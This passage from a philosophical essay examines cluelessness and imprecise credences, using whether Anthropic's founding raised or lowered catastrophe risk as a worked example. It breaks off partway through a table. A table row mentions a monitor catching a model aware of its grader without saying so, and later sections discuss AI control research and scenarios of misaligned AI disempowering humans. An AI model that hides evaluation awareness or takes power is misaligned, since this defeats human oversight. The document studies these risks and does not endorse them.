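Starting the Holocaust also changed which people came to exist. By this reasoning, a consequentialist can't tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But he obviously did, so consequentialism must be false.

Even trivial acts can change who is born. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' difference almost always means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will live a different life from the one who would otherwise have been born, and will have different descendants. Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the number of people affected probably grows with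 each generation, whereas earlier philosophers hoped that an act's effects would fade over time.

One also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Suppose an act has *n* unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Their sum will on average be about 0.8 × √n units away from zero, or 8 units for 100 effects and 80 for 10,000. As *n* increases, the sum shrinks relative to the number of effects but grows relative to the one unit of good that the old woman gets from the help.

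MIT OpenCourseWare suggests two other ways to resist the argument. One is that perhaps Germany would have carried out the Holocaust without Hitler, much as Anthropic says that powerful AI is coming regardless. The other is that an act's consequences may not include what other people later choose to do, in which case a rival's decision to rush a model would not be a consequence of Anthropic's founding. But the reason to help people in a famine doesn't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. Net effect on risk, as defined at the start, also includes rivals' choices, whoever is to blame for them.

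### Expected value and symmetry

Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about which of two acts will have the better actual consequences. But consequentialists can judge acts by their expected value instead.

Helping the old woman might lead, in countless ways, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. For each of them, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her has that result. Let *q* be one's credence that a dictator arises only if one helps, and *D* the harm the dictator would do. By symmetry, the credence that a dictator arises only if one doesn't help is also *q*. The two possibilities then contribute −*qD* + *qD* = 0 to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, however large *D* is. If every unforeseeable effect has a counterpart like this, only the foreseeable benefit remains.

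If helping has a foreseeable benefit of one unit and 10,000 unforeseeable effects of one unit each, the chance that it turns out better than not helping is only about 50.4%, but its expected advantage is still one unit.

Lenman anticipated this reply and objected that it relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. That principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give red a credence of 1/2 by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or 1/10 by listing ten colours. Many philosophers have rejected the principle for this reason.

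Greaves answers that such puzzles refute only the unrestricted version of the principle. Almost everyone gives heads a credence of one half when they know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to flip it. Patients who trust a doctor's reading of a medical trial rely on similar reasoning, because the standard analysis starts by treating the possibilities evenly. Greaves concedes that nobody has yet stated exactly when the principle applies, but thinks it plainly applies to the case of the old woman.

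*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a later essay that shares Lenman's title, replies to his other objections to expected value. Lenman thought that a foreseeable reason to save a life becomes extremely weak beside such huge unknown stakes, "a drop in the ocean". The essay responds that the reason's strength depends on the value of the life, which stays the same however large the unknown stakes are. Lenman also called it sophistry to treat an act known to have massive effects of unknown direction like one known to have no important effects. The essay agrees that these situations differ, but argues that the difference should affect how anxious people feel and how much they want more information, since neither situation gives them a reason to act differently.

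Even if Lenman were right about how little people can know, it might not follow that consequentialism is false. Chappell (2023), in *The cluelessness objection*, imagines someone who has no clue which way to pull a lever to save the world. This would be a terrible position, but it wouldn't show that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Non-consequentialists have a problem too. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that ordinary moral rules against doing harm, combined with plausible assumptions about long-run effects, imply that people should do as little as possible.

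### When the reasons are not symmetrical

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's simple cluelessness and thinks that they pose no real problem. Complex cluelessness is harder. It arises between two acts when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. There are also some reasons to think the opposite.
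3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because there is good data on how many deaths the nets prevent. The standard calculation counts only the deaths prevented among children under five, and on that basis alone the charity does better than most others.

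But saving a child also affects other people. It adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families have, by an amount that is hard to estimate. If the population ends up larger, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services may make governments less inclined to provide their own and citizens less inclined to demand that they do.

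A small calculation shows how much depends on these arguments. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is 1 unit and its effect through population is either +10 or −10. If *p* is the credence that the population effect is good, then

expected value = 1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9

The donation is worth 1 unit if p = 0.5, as the evaluators say, but −1 unit if p = 0.4. Its value changes sign at p = 0.45, and few people could explain why their credence should be 0.5 rather than 0.4.

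The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are about different things, so they aren't symmetrical. As Greaves points out, no plausible principle requires people to give a claim a credence of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Greaves thinks this kind of doubt affects what people do. Some people who sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, give less than they otherwise would, or nothing, because they aren't confident that their money helps.

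### A lab's entry into the frontier

Founding Anthropic had chaotic effects on which jobs people took, when they travelled and which partners they met, so some people had children who would not otherwise have existed. One of those children might cause or prevent a catastrophe. But the same is true of the children people would have had if nobody had founded the company, so these possibilities cancel in expectation.

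The effects that people argue about are different. Compared with a world in which nobody founded Anthropic, there are specific reasons on each side:

| Channel | Reason to think entry lowers risk | Reason to think entry raises risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Anthropic's monitor detected that a model was aware of its grader when nothing the model wrote mentioned this | Work that makes models safer often makes them more useful, which brings in money for stronger ones |
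| Competition | Amodei reports that rivals take more interest in a safety practice when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it | Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and Zarkesh thinks the company made the race considerably faster |
| Commitments | Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and several laws built on such frameworks | Many people wrongly believed that Anthropic's promise to pause was binding, which may have made a law seem less urgent |

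None of these reasons has an equally plausible counterpart pointing the other way. It is easy to see how an extra competitor could make other companies hurry, but much harder to see how its absence would make them hurry by the same amount. The lab question therefore meets Greaves's first two conditions, which require only some reason on each side, even though the evidence varies in quality and some of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

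The third condition is more debatable. Part of the weighing has a clear method, which is to compare safety gained with weeks lost, as described earlier. But Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the weeks differed severalfold, and there is no agreed value for a week. Comparing eleven published frameworks with a faster race is harder still, because it requires first judging how much difference each framework made and how the other companies would have behaved otherwise.

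The third condition can also hold for some people and not others. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's rivals would race whatever it did, so he may find the weighing fairly clear. Someone who finds both his account and Zarkesh's credible, and has no way to choose between them, is in the position Greaves describes. Whether the condition holds can change over time too. The founders had to decide in 2021, before any of the frameworks in the table existed, so they may have been clueless about things that people can now partly observe.

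Estimating Anthropic's net effect on the risk of catastrophe is a narrower task than the one Greaves considers. A donor who wants to know whether bednets make the world better must decide whether a larger population is good, but someone estimating risk does not have to settle such questions of value. They could have a firm view on whether the company makes a catastrophe more likely and still be clueless about whether it makes the world better overall.

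Knowing that an organisation is trying to prevent a catastrophe doesn't show whether its work makes one more or less likely. Some people think working directly on the long-term future avoids cluelessness. The later *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* mentions efforts to prevent existential catastrophe as a case where longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, are reasonably confident of doing good. Anthropic's founders aimed to prevent such a catastrophe, but the company both studies how to control powerful AI and builds it.

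### Wide ranges, chaos and even odds

Complex cluelessness is easy to confuse with other kinds of doubt, such as being very uncertain about an outcome. The invented ledger had a very wide range, but someone who accepts its best guesses would still conclude that the lab lowers risk in expectation. *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell, 2019) presents a formal model meant to show that cluelessness is more than a wide spread of possible values, and that standard decision theory can't handle it.

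Chaos alone doesn't produce complex cluelessness. Nobody can predict how moving a hand to the left will affect hurricanes, but nobody has a reason to think that moving it left is worse than moving it right. The lab question is difficult because people have conflicting reasons to think that a lab raises or lowers risk.

Someone with a credence of exactly one half that a lab reduces risk may still have a clear verdict on its expected effect, because the sizes of the possible effects matter too. The expected effect would be zero only if the good and bad effects were equally large, and that person could then treat the worlds with and without the lab as equally risky.

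Greaves compares such a tie to the story of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people would simply pick one, without much discomfort. Complex cluelessness feels worse because the person doesn't judge the options to be equal. Slightly improving one option can test for this. If the worlds with and without a lab were exactly tied, one more useful safety paper from the lab would make the world with the lab better. But the extra paper wouldn't settle the question for someone who can't tell whether the lab sped up the race by a week or a year.

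Greaves leaves open exactly what cluelessness is. One possibility is that a rational person settles on a credence and uses it, in which case cluelessness poses no special problem. Greaves explores the alternative of representing a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, where which act is better depends on the function used.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Lok Lam Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Suppose researchers find that old women often tell their grandchildren about strangers who helped them, and that children who hear such stories grow up to be more charitable. Some of those grandchildren may then give to the kind of charity that Greaves counts as a complex case. Helping an old woman across the road would therefore have systematic long-run effects too. It is less plausible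 that ignoring her would make the grandchildren more generous. Yim concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes, because most acts that matter morally affect other people.

One can answer this by applying the distinction to individual effects instead of whole acts. Helping the old woman has chaotic effects, which cancel in expectation, and perhaps a faint systematic effect on her grandchildren, which doesn't. The distinction still holds, but a single act can have effects of both kinds. Thinking through all the faint systematic effects would take longer than most decisions are worth, which is a good practical reason to stop, but not evidence that they add up to zero.

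Other critics draw the opposite lesson from the same examples. They say all uncertainty lies on one scale, so people should use expected value throughout and take more care when their estimates rest on little evidence. Greaves gives them some support by observing that everyday choices also meet the three conditions. People have conflicting reasons, and no agreed way to weigh them, when they choose a degree course or decide whether to give up caffeine, yet few feel paralysed. Greaves suggests that either donors worry too much or the three conditions don't capture what troubles them.

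Neither version of the objection makes it easier to tell whether the lab raises or lowers risk on net. If the difference between simple and complex cluelessness is one of degree, Anthropic is well towards the complex end, since its possible systematic effects are large and people have specific evidence for them in both directions. Someone who uses expected value throughout still needs to put a number on each of these effects.

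### Fragile credences and further inquiry

In reply to Greaves, Gregory Lewis proposes that what matters is how much further investigation would change a credence. He calls a credence resilient if more thought would hardly change it, and fragile if it probably would. People can't learn through study which hand movements prevent hurricanes, so their even odds are resilient and they can stop thinking about the question. A guess about whether economic growth in poor countries improves the long-term future is fragile, because a month's work might well change it. On this view, complex cluelessness is mainly a reason to investigate, and someone without time to do so should act on their best guess.

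Suppose a funder's best guess is that supporting a lab would lower risk by 0.1 points, and that a year of research would change this estimate to either −0.5 or +0.3, with equal probability. Supporting the lab now has an expected effect of −0.1. If the funder waits and supports the lab only if the estimate becomes −0.5, the expected effect is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25. The research is therefore worth 0.15 points, minus any benefit lost by waiting a year. It would have no value here if it couldn't change the estimate.

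Lewis's account also helps identify which evidence to look for. The ledger's sign was most sensitive to the competition estimate, and records of how OpenAI and Google changed their release schedules after Anthropic's launches could shift that estimate substantially. More precise measurements of one safety technique would probably be easier to get, but less likely to change the sign.

Lewis uses forecasting to show that best guesses are worth having. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. No country did, so his Brier score was 0.02. This score measures a forecaster's squared errors, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.5. Across many questions, he averaged about 0.23, while the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. Evidently,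 people who know little about a complicated political question can still do better than chance.

Forecasters find out whether they were right and can learn from it, but nobody will ever observe what would have happened without Anthropic, which weakens the comparison between forecasting and judging a lab's effect. Lewis replies that forecasters also have to make long chains of uncertain inferences, often without a close precedent, and still beat chance. Trammell, who is less optimistic about quick guesses, holds that a person may have to think about a question for anywhere from a fraction of a second to thousands of years before their guesses beat chance. Lewis takes the forecasters' record as evidence that this time is usually short, but that record comes from questions that resolved within a few months or years, so it is little evidence of how long the lab question would take.

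Some credences about Anthropic may also be resilient without being symmetrical. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it much more cautious, or they might have lost every argument and helped it go faster. Interviews and old emails could reveal something about this, but more research would probably stop helping at some point. Lewis would still give a precise best guess. Someone who feels clueless may doubt that any one number is better supported than its neighbours. The same doubt applies to the funder's calculation, which needed a probability for each way the research might turn out.

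## Using sets of probabilities instead of one best guess

Some philosophers respond to this doubt by giving up the single number. They argue that if the evidence supports a credence of 0.5 no better than 0.45 or 0.55, a rational person's beliefs should be as unspecific as the evidence. They represent such beliefs with a set of probability functions called a representor. Each function gives an exact probability to every claim, and the set includes every function that fits the evidence well enough. When new evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately, the standard rule according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

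Credences of this kind are imprecise. A representor, the set of probability functions that describes them, doesn't weight its members by how likely they are. Someone who has many guesses and thinks the middle ones more likely does have such weights, and can use them to average the guesses into a single number. A representor also differs from the bounds discussed earlier, which limited the size of an effect rather than its probability.

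### A credence of 0.4 to 0.6

In *Ask Me Anything!*, MacAskill (2019) imagines Jane, who is deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. She is confident that speeding up AI is bad, but her credence that taking the job would speed it up spans 0.4 to 0.6. Taking the job is better under some of the probability functions in her set, and turning it down is better under others.

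The same range can describe beliefs about a whole lab. Suppose a lab raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if it speeds up the race and lowers it by 1 point otherwise. (The sizes are invented.) If *p* is the credence in a speed-up, then

expected net effect = p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is −0.2 points at p = 0.4 and +0.2 at p = 0.6. Someone with Jane's credences can't say whether the lab raises or lowers risk in expectation.

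Someone with the imprecise credence also can't say that the lab makes no difference. Suppose the lab adds a safety measure that is certain to lower risk by 0.05 points. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 would now prefer the world with the lab, because the measure breaks an exact tie, as the extra safety paper did earlier. With the imprecise credence, the range moves to −0.25 to +0.15, which still includes zero. By the sweetening test, two options were not equally good if a small, sure improvement to one of them doesn't settle the comparison. The measure still lowers the expected risk according to every function, and a sure reduction of more than 0.2 points would be enough to settle it.

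Similarly, evidence can be too weak to settle a comparison. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written at length against precise credences, uses the example of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Nearly 34,000 people signed it. If someone couldn't tell whether a pause would raise or lower risk, another 6,000 signatures would be some evidence in favour of a pause, but probably not enough for them to decide.

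The test shows how someone compares two options, but not whether they should compare them that way. A person who is unmoved by a difference of 0.05 points may have a usable best guess that they haven't bothered to work out.

### Four rules for choosing

Someone with a single probability function can choose the option with the best expected result. With a set of functions, an option may have many expected results, and people need another rule. These are four of the main candidates:

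| Rule | What a person may choose |
|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless one particular alternative is better according to every function |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best according to at least one function |
| Gamma-maximin (worst-case choice) | The option whose worst expected result is least bad |
| Hurwicz midpoint | The option with the best midpoint between its highest and lowest expected results |

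Under maximality, a person with Jane's credences may choose either the world with the lab or the world without it, even after adding the sure 0.05-point reduction. E-admissibility permits the same choices, as it always does when there are only two options.

The two rules can disagree about a third option, such as a lab half the size. In either case, this lab would have half the effect but would also add 0.02 points of risk because it can't afford good security.

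| Credence in a speed-up | Full-size lab | Half-size lab | No lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.02 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.12 | 0 |

The half-size lab is not the best option at either of these credences or any between them, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it, because it beats having no lab at 0.4 and beats the full-size lab at 0.6. Maximality therefore lets someone compromise between two views of Anthropic, even when everyone with a definite view would choose something else.

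Worst-case choice applied to differences gives a definite answer, but whenever the sign is undetermined, it favours whichever world one treats as the default. If the default is a world without the lab, the lab's worst expected effect is +0.2, while having no lab has an effect of zero by definition, so the rule favours having no lab. If the default is the world with the lab, the worst expected effect of removing it is also +0.2, so the rule favours keeping it.

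One can avoid this by comparing the total chance of catastrophe in each world instead of the difference between them. But then it matters what the world without the lab is like. Suppose it is fairly safe if rivals hurry only in response to the lab, and more dangerous if they race regardless:

| | Rivals hurry because of the lab | Rivals race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | 9% | 12% |
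| With the lab | 10% | 11% |

The lab still raises risk by 1 point in one case and lowers it by 1 point in the other. With a credence of 0.4 to 0.6 that rivals hurry because of the lab, the expected chance of catastrophe is 10.2% to 10.8% without the lab and 10.4% to 10.6% with it. Choosing by the worst case now favours the lab because, like insurance, it helps most where the danger is greatest. If the chance without the lab were 10% in both cases, the range with it would be 9.8% to 10.2%, and the same rule would reject the lab.

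In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that an altruist who dislikes unknown odds should worry about unknown odds for the world, not about how uncertain their own contribution is. Suppose you will receive $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls. You may add a $100 bet on black, either on the same draw or on a draw from a second urn that you know is half red and half black. The second urn has clearer odds, but betting on black in the same draw guarantees you $100. Similarly, a lab whose own effect is very uncertain might make the world's overall prospects less uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill also consider it irrational to dislike unknown odds at all.

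Under the Hurwicz midpoint, a version of a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, the original lab and no lab are tied because the midpoint of −0.2 and +0.2 is zero. The sure reduction then breaks the tie in the lab's favour.

| Rule | Original lab | Lab with a sure 0.05-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either choice permitted | Either choice permitted |
| E-admissibility | Either choice permitted | Either choice permitted |
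| Worst case, net effect against a world without the lab | No lab | No lab |
| Worst case, total chance of catastrophe (9% and 12% without the lab) | Lab | Lab |
| Hurwicz midpoint | Tie | Lab |

In this example the midpoint rule gives the same answers as a precise credence of 0.5, so it fails to capture what the set was meant to express. It also depends heavily on the ends of the range. In reply to MacAskill, Carl Shulman called 0.4 to 0.6 an "awfully (in)convenient interval", because it is the only interval of that length with an average effect of exactly zero. If the upper end were 0.7, the lab's midpoint would be +0.1, which the sure reduction would not offset.

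### Mogensen's argument about charities

The best-known argument from imprecise credences to cluelessness is about charities. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500. To most effective altruists the choice is obvious. Mogensen argues that a donor who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity:

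1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and ambiguous to justify precise probabilities, so a rational donor has a set of probability functions.
3. The functions differ enough that at least one of them favours Make-A-Wish.
4. Maximality is the right rule, so a donor should prefer one charity only if every function favours it.
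5. The donor therefore need not prefer the malaria charity, and need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

Emphasising long-run effects makes it easy to find a probability function that favours Make-A-Wish. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If bednets affect population, and population affects technology and the environment, a function can favour Make-A-Wish by attributing only a minute increase in extinction risk to bednets.

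Mogensen admits he can't prove that the functions differ that much, because nobody has a good theory of how wide the set should be. One proposal, that the set should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, gives the wrong answer when someone picks a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by a coin equally biased towards the other. The chosen coin could have any bias, yet the right credence for each side is exactly one half. Mogensen relies instead on the intuition that the functions do differ that much, which he thinks most people share.

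Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality. If donors could choose among more charities, E-admissibility might avoid his conclusion that they may give to Make-A-Wish. Supporting family planning would presumably be better than granting a wish under a probability function on which bednets do harm by increasing the population. If every function unfavourable to bednets has some such alternative, Make-A-Wish is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen doubts that reliable alternatives always exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have failed or backfired. He also objects that E-admissibility forbids a common preference for bets with known odds, and that worst-case choice requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were right.

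Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists are right about which charities are best. But he knows of no decision theory that gives great weight to the long-run future, supports their rankings and fully accounts for the depth of our uncertainty. He expects efforts to reduce extinction risk to face the same problem, because there is little evidence that they work.

The argument applies more easily to an AI lab than to bednets. The question is already about the probability of a catastrophe, so the argument doesn't need the premise about long-run value. A probability function on which the lab does harm need only give substantial weight to Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic sped up the race, rather than rely on a long chain of guesses about population. But someone who finds Zarkesh's account implausible can leave that function out of their set, and may then reach a verdict.

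### The case for one best guess

In an example like Jane's, a slight change to one end of the range can remove a verdict. If the credence in a speed-up runs from 0.3 to 0.49, the lab's net effect runs from −0.4 to −0.02 and every probability function favours the lab. If the upper end is 0.51 instead, the net effect runs up to +0.02 and maximality permits either choice. Averaging over the range would give nearly the same result in both cases. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that a single function can block a comparison however many others support it. Few people could say whether 0.51 belongs in their set, so the ends of the range are as arbitrary as the single number they replaced, and they can affect the verdict more.

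Lewis thinks people usually have a sense of which probability functions are more plausible. Someone may think the chance of rain could be 5% or 70% and still find one figure more reasonable. Combining such impressions into one estimate is imperfect, but he thinks it is better than discarding them.

Sets can also make it hard to learn. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your set includes functions that give heads every probability between 0 and 1. A simple type of function treats its starting opinion as if it came from earlier flips, *a* heads and *b* tails. After *h* heads in *n* real flips, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

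(a + h) / (a + b + n)

If 90 of 100 flips land heads, a function with a = 1 and b = 1 gives 91/102, or about 89%. One with a = 1 and b = 10,000 gives 91/10,101, which is under 1%. However many times you flip the coin, the full set contains functions that stay near zero, so your range never narrows. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Records of how OpenAI and Google responded to Anthropic's launches would be much weaker evidence than 100 coin flips, so even functions that are only a little slow to respond to evidence could keep the sign of Anthropic's net effect undetermined. You can avoid the problem by leaving out the functions that respond too slowly, but then you have to choose a cutoff.

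Another objection is that imprecise credences can lead people to turn down a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers someone who knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B does the reverse, so accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. If the person's credence in the claim is 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50. Maximality therefore lets them decline the first bet and then the second, and gain nothing. Similarly, a funder might decline to support a lab, and then decline to support a group that would limit the damage if the lab sped up the race, even though the two grants together were certain to lower risk.

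One reply is to judge whole plans instead of single choices. Accepting both bets is $5 better than declining both under every probability function, so maximality applied to plans forbids declining both. But if you decline the first bet anyway, the second bet has the same prospects for you as for someone who was never offered the first, so it is odd that you should have to accept it when they don't.

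Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the intuitive answer to Elga's puzzle, then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid. People who choose by the worst case also avoid the loss if they plan ahead, because they can count on the $5 once they see that accepting the first bet will lead them to accept the second. So the bets are a stronger objection to applying maximality one choice at a time than to imprecise credences in general. Philosophers and others still disagree about how much the bets show, and Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, strongly agrees with Elga.

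The most practical complaint is that people who must act get no advice. As MacAskill points out, someone who cares about the long-term future, has imprecise credences and uses a permissive rule may do almost anything they were seriously considering. Telling a regulator that approving and rejecting a training run are both permissible won't help them choose. Shulman thinks imprecision also throws away useful information, and cites Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance* for evidence that coarser probabilities make forecasts worse. Lewis adds that the forecasters described earlier could profit from bets that someone with a wide enough range would have no reason to accept.

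### Whether work on AI risk survives imprecision

Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether imprecise credences are rational. They argue that any plausible amount of imprecision leaves the case for work on AI risk intact. To show what it would take to undermine that case, they combine three very pessimistic estimates: only 10^14 people will live in the future, AI has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and $1 billion of careful spending reduces that chance by 0.001% of its value. The expected number of lives saved is then

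10^14 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 per $1 billion

or 0.001 lives per $100, which is less than bednets save. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set contains a function this pessimistic, although they are less sure of this than that it would be unreasonable as a single best guess.

This reply addresses the worry that AI safety spending achieves very little. It doesn't rule out probability functions on which the spending does harm, and those are the ones that make the sign of a lab's net effect uncertain. The paper also says it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is plausible for a grant to study how to control AI. But a frontier lab also builds AI, so a person can accept the claim about safety work and still include functions on which the lab raises risk.

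### DiGiovanni's case against precise credences

DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that people must always judge one possibility to be more likely than another, less likely, or equally likely. He thinks sometimes none of these judgments is right. People can still know something in such cases, since a range from 0.4 to 0.6 rules out probabilities below 0.4 and above 0.6.

Lewis suggests weighting the functions by plausibility. DiGiovanni replies that the weights are often as hard to justify as the original number. Using equal weights doesn't help, because the answer, including its sign, can depend on what one weights equally. Suppose a lab speeds up the race only if rivals feel threatened by it and are then able to work faster. Suppose also that the credence in the first step, and in the second given the first, each range from 0.5 to 0.9. Weighting each range evenly gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,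 and a lab with the 1-point effects used above then lowers expected risk by 0.02 points. But the credence in both steps together ranges from 0.25 to 0.81. Weighting that range evenly gives 0.53, so the lab raises expected risk by 0.06 points.

The example also shows how doubt about separate steps accumulates. Shulman expects a bit of information about each part of a question to improve the overall answer, but DiGiovanni thinks moderate imprecision about each part can leave the total severely imprecise. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters who give exact numbers do better than chance, but says this doesn't show how precise anyone should be about an unprecedented event in the distant future. We would first have to judge how well skill at predicting elections carries over to such an event, and that judgement may be imprecise too.

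He concedes that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary. He thinks they are vague, like the number of grains that makes a heap, and that an exact interval is only a rough model of a vague belief. But he argues that some arbitrariness in the model doesn't justify the much greater arbitrariness of picking one number. This is a fair answer about belief, but it is less satisfying for choices under maximality, which depend so heavily on those ends.

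DiGiovanni answers the complaint about advice by saying that people have reasons for acting besides their estimates of total consequences. When those estimates don't settle the matter, a person can turn to moral duties, such as not taking part in something they think is wrong, or spend more time thinking about how to decide. For example, an engineer who can't tell whether Anthropic raises or lowers risk could still refuse a job there if the job involved misleading the public.

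His view also makes some research less valuable than Lewis's account suggests. Suppose a year's study of safety techniques showed that a lab's research lowers risk by 0.05 points more than people thought, but left the lab's effect on the race as uncertain as before. The study could settle the lab's sign for someone with a precise credence near 0.5. But the range for someone with Jane's credences would still include zero, so they would need evidence about the race itself.

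## Effects that nobody has thought of

Better evidence about the race would only improve estimates of effects that somebody has already thought of. Effects that nobody has thought of could be larger than all of these. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that this kind of ignorance leaves people who care impartially about consequences with no reason to prefer one act to another. Such people give weight to everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time.

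### The argument

Unawareness includes both possibilities that nobody has thought of and possibilities that people have thought of only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could describe a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips or one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

An outcome as coarse as "misaligned AI takes over" has no single value. Suppose the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 0.5. In DiGiovanni's example, one probability function gives the paperclip future a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, while a second function reverses the weights. The outcome is then worth 0.1 under the first function and 0.4 under the second. Since every outcome is this coarse, the expected value of an act is a set of numbers. DiGiovanni ranks one act above another only if it does better under every function, as maximality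 requires.

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary breaks the argument into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Impartial concern for consequences justifies preferring A to B only if you expect, in some sense, that an idealised version of yourself would give A the higher expected value. This idealised self could add up all the possible consequences.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no basis for expecting your idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
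3. Because of unawareness, people's understanding of any two acts really is that coarse.
4. Impartial concern for consequences therefore doesn't justify preferring any act to any other.

The conclusion leaves other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, untouched.

The third premise needs the most defence, because people often make good decisions without imagining every outcome. DiGiovanni argues that they can do this because they usually understand the relevant mechanisms or have a record of success in similar cases. For example, people don't worry that a sandwich will kill them in some unimagined way, because they know roughly what sandwiches do and have eaten many of them. He thinks that people who try to improve the very long run have neither advantage. They have repeatedly found considerations that reverse their earlier verdicts. Early warnings about AI, for example, seemed clearly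 helpful, but may have encouraged people to found the labs that now race to build it.

### The catch-all

DiGiovanni calls everything outside the listed hypotheses the catch-all. The invented ledger has no row for it. The ledger's total of −0.3 would become positive if the unlisted effects raised risk by more than 0.3 points, and nothing in the ledger shows whether they do.

The effects on a list are a biased sample, so they may not be a reliable guide to the unlisted ones. People who like to take action may think more readily of ways a project helps, while risk-averse people may think of ways it could go wrong. The effects people think of also depend on their interests, what they happen to read and who they talk to.

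Suppose someone lists eight effects of a lab, each of which changes risk by 0.1 points. Six lower risk and two raise it, for a total of −0.4. The table shows what the total would be if it included the effects the person missed, under different assumptions about what share of each kind the person noticed. All the numbers are invented.

| Share noticed of effects that lower risk | Share noticed of effects that raise risk | Full number of each | Full total |
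|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 15 lower, 5 raise | −1.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 10 lower, 10 raise | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 lower, 20 raise | +1.0 |

The same list is consistent with all three totals. Choosing between them requires knowing how biased the search was, and people can't easily observe bias in their own searches.

Anthropic is a somewhat better case than most because people with opposite biases have searched for its effects. Its founders had reason to look for benefits and its critics to look for harms, so a combined list should be less skewed than either side's. But many of these people read the same forums and worry about the same scenarios, so they may have missed the same things.

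Dividing the possibilities into exhaustive categories doesn't solve the problem either. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether one lab is far ahead, produce 1,024 categories that together cover every possibility. Each category is still coarse, so anyone judging a lab's effect on risk within it has to imagine more specific scenarios and will again leave some out.

### A safety programme with guessed inputs

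DiGiovanni works through the example of a research programme on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they want to. He sorts the long-term future into four end states and multiplies the programme's effect on the probability of each by the value of that state. He calls the inputs "wild guesses" and argues that nobody has grounds for a much narrower range.

The table shows two cases from his results that differ only in the value of a future led by relatively benevolent humans. In this calculation, a plus sign means that the programme makes the future better, whereas elsewhere it means that a lab raises risk.

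| End state | Change in probability | Value in case A | Contribution | Value in case B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans settle space | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Relatively benevolent humans settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
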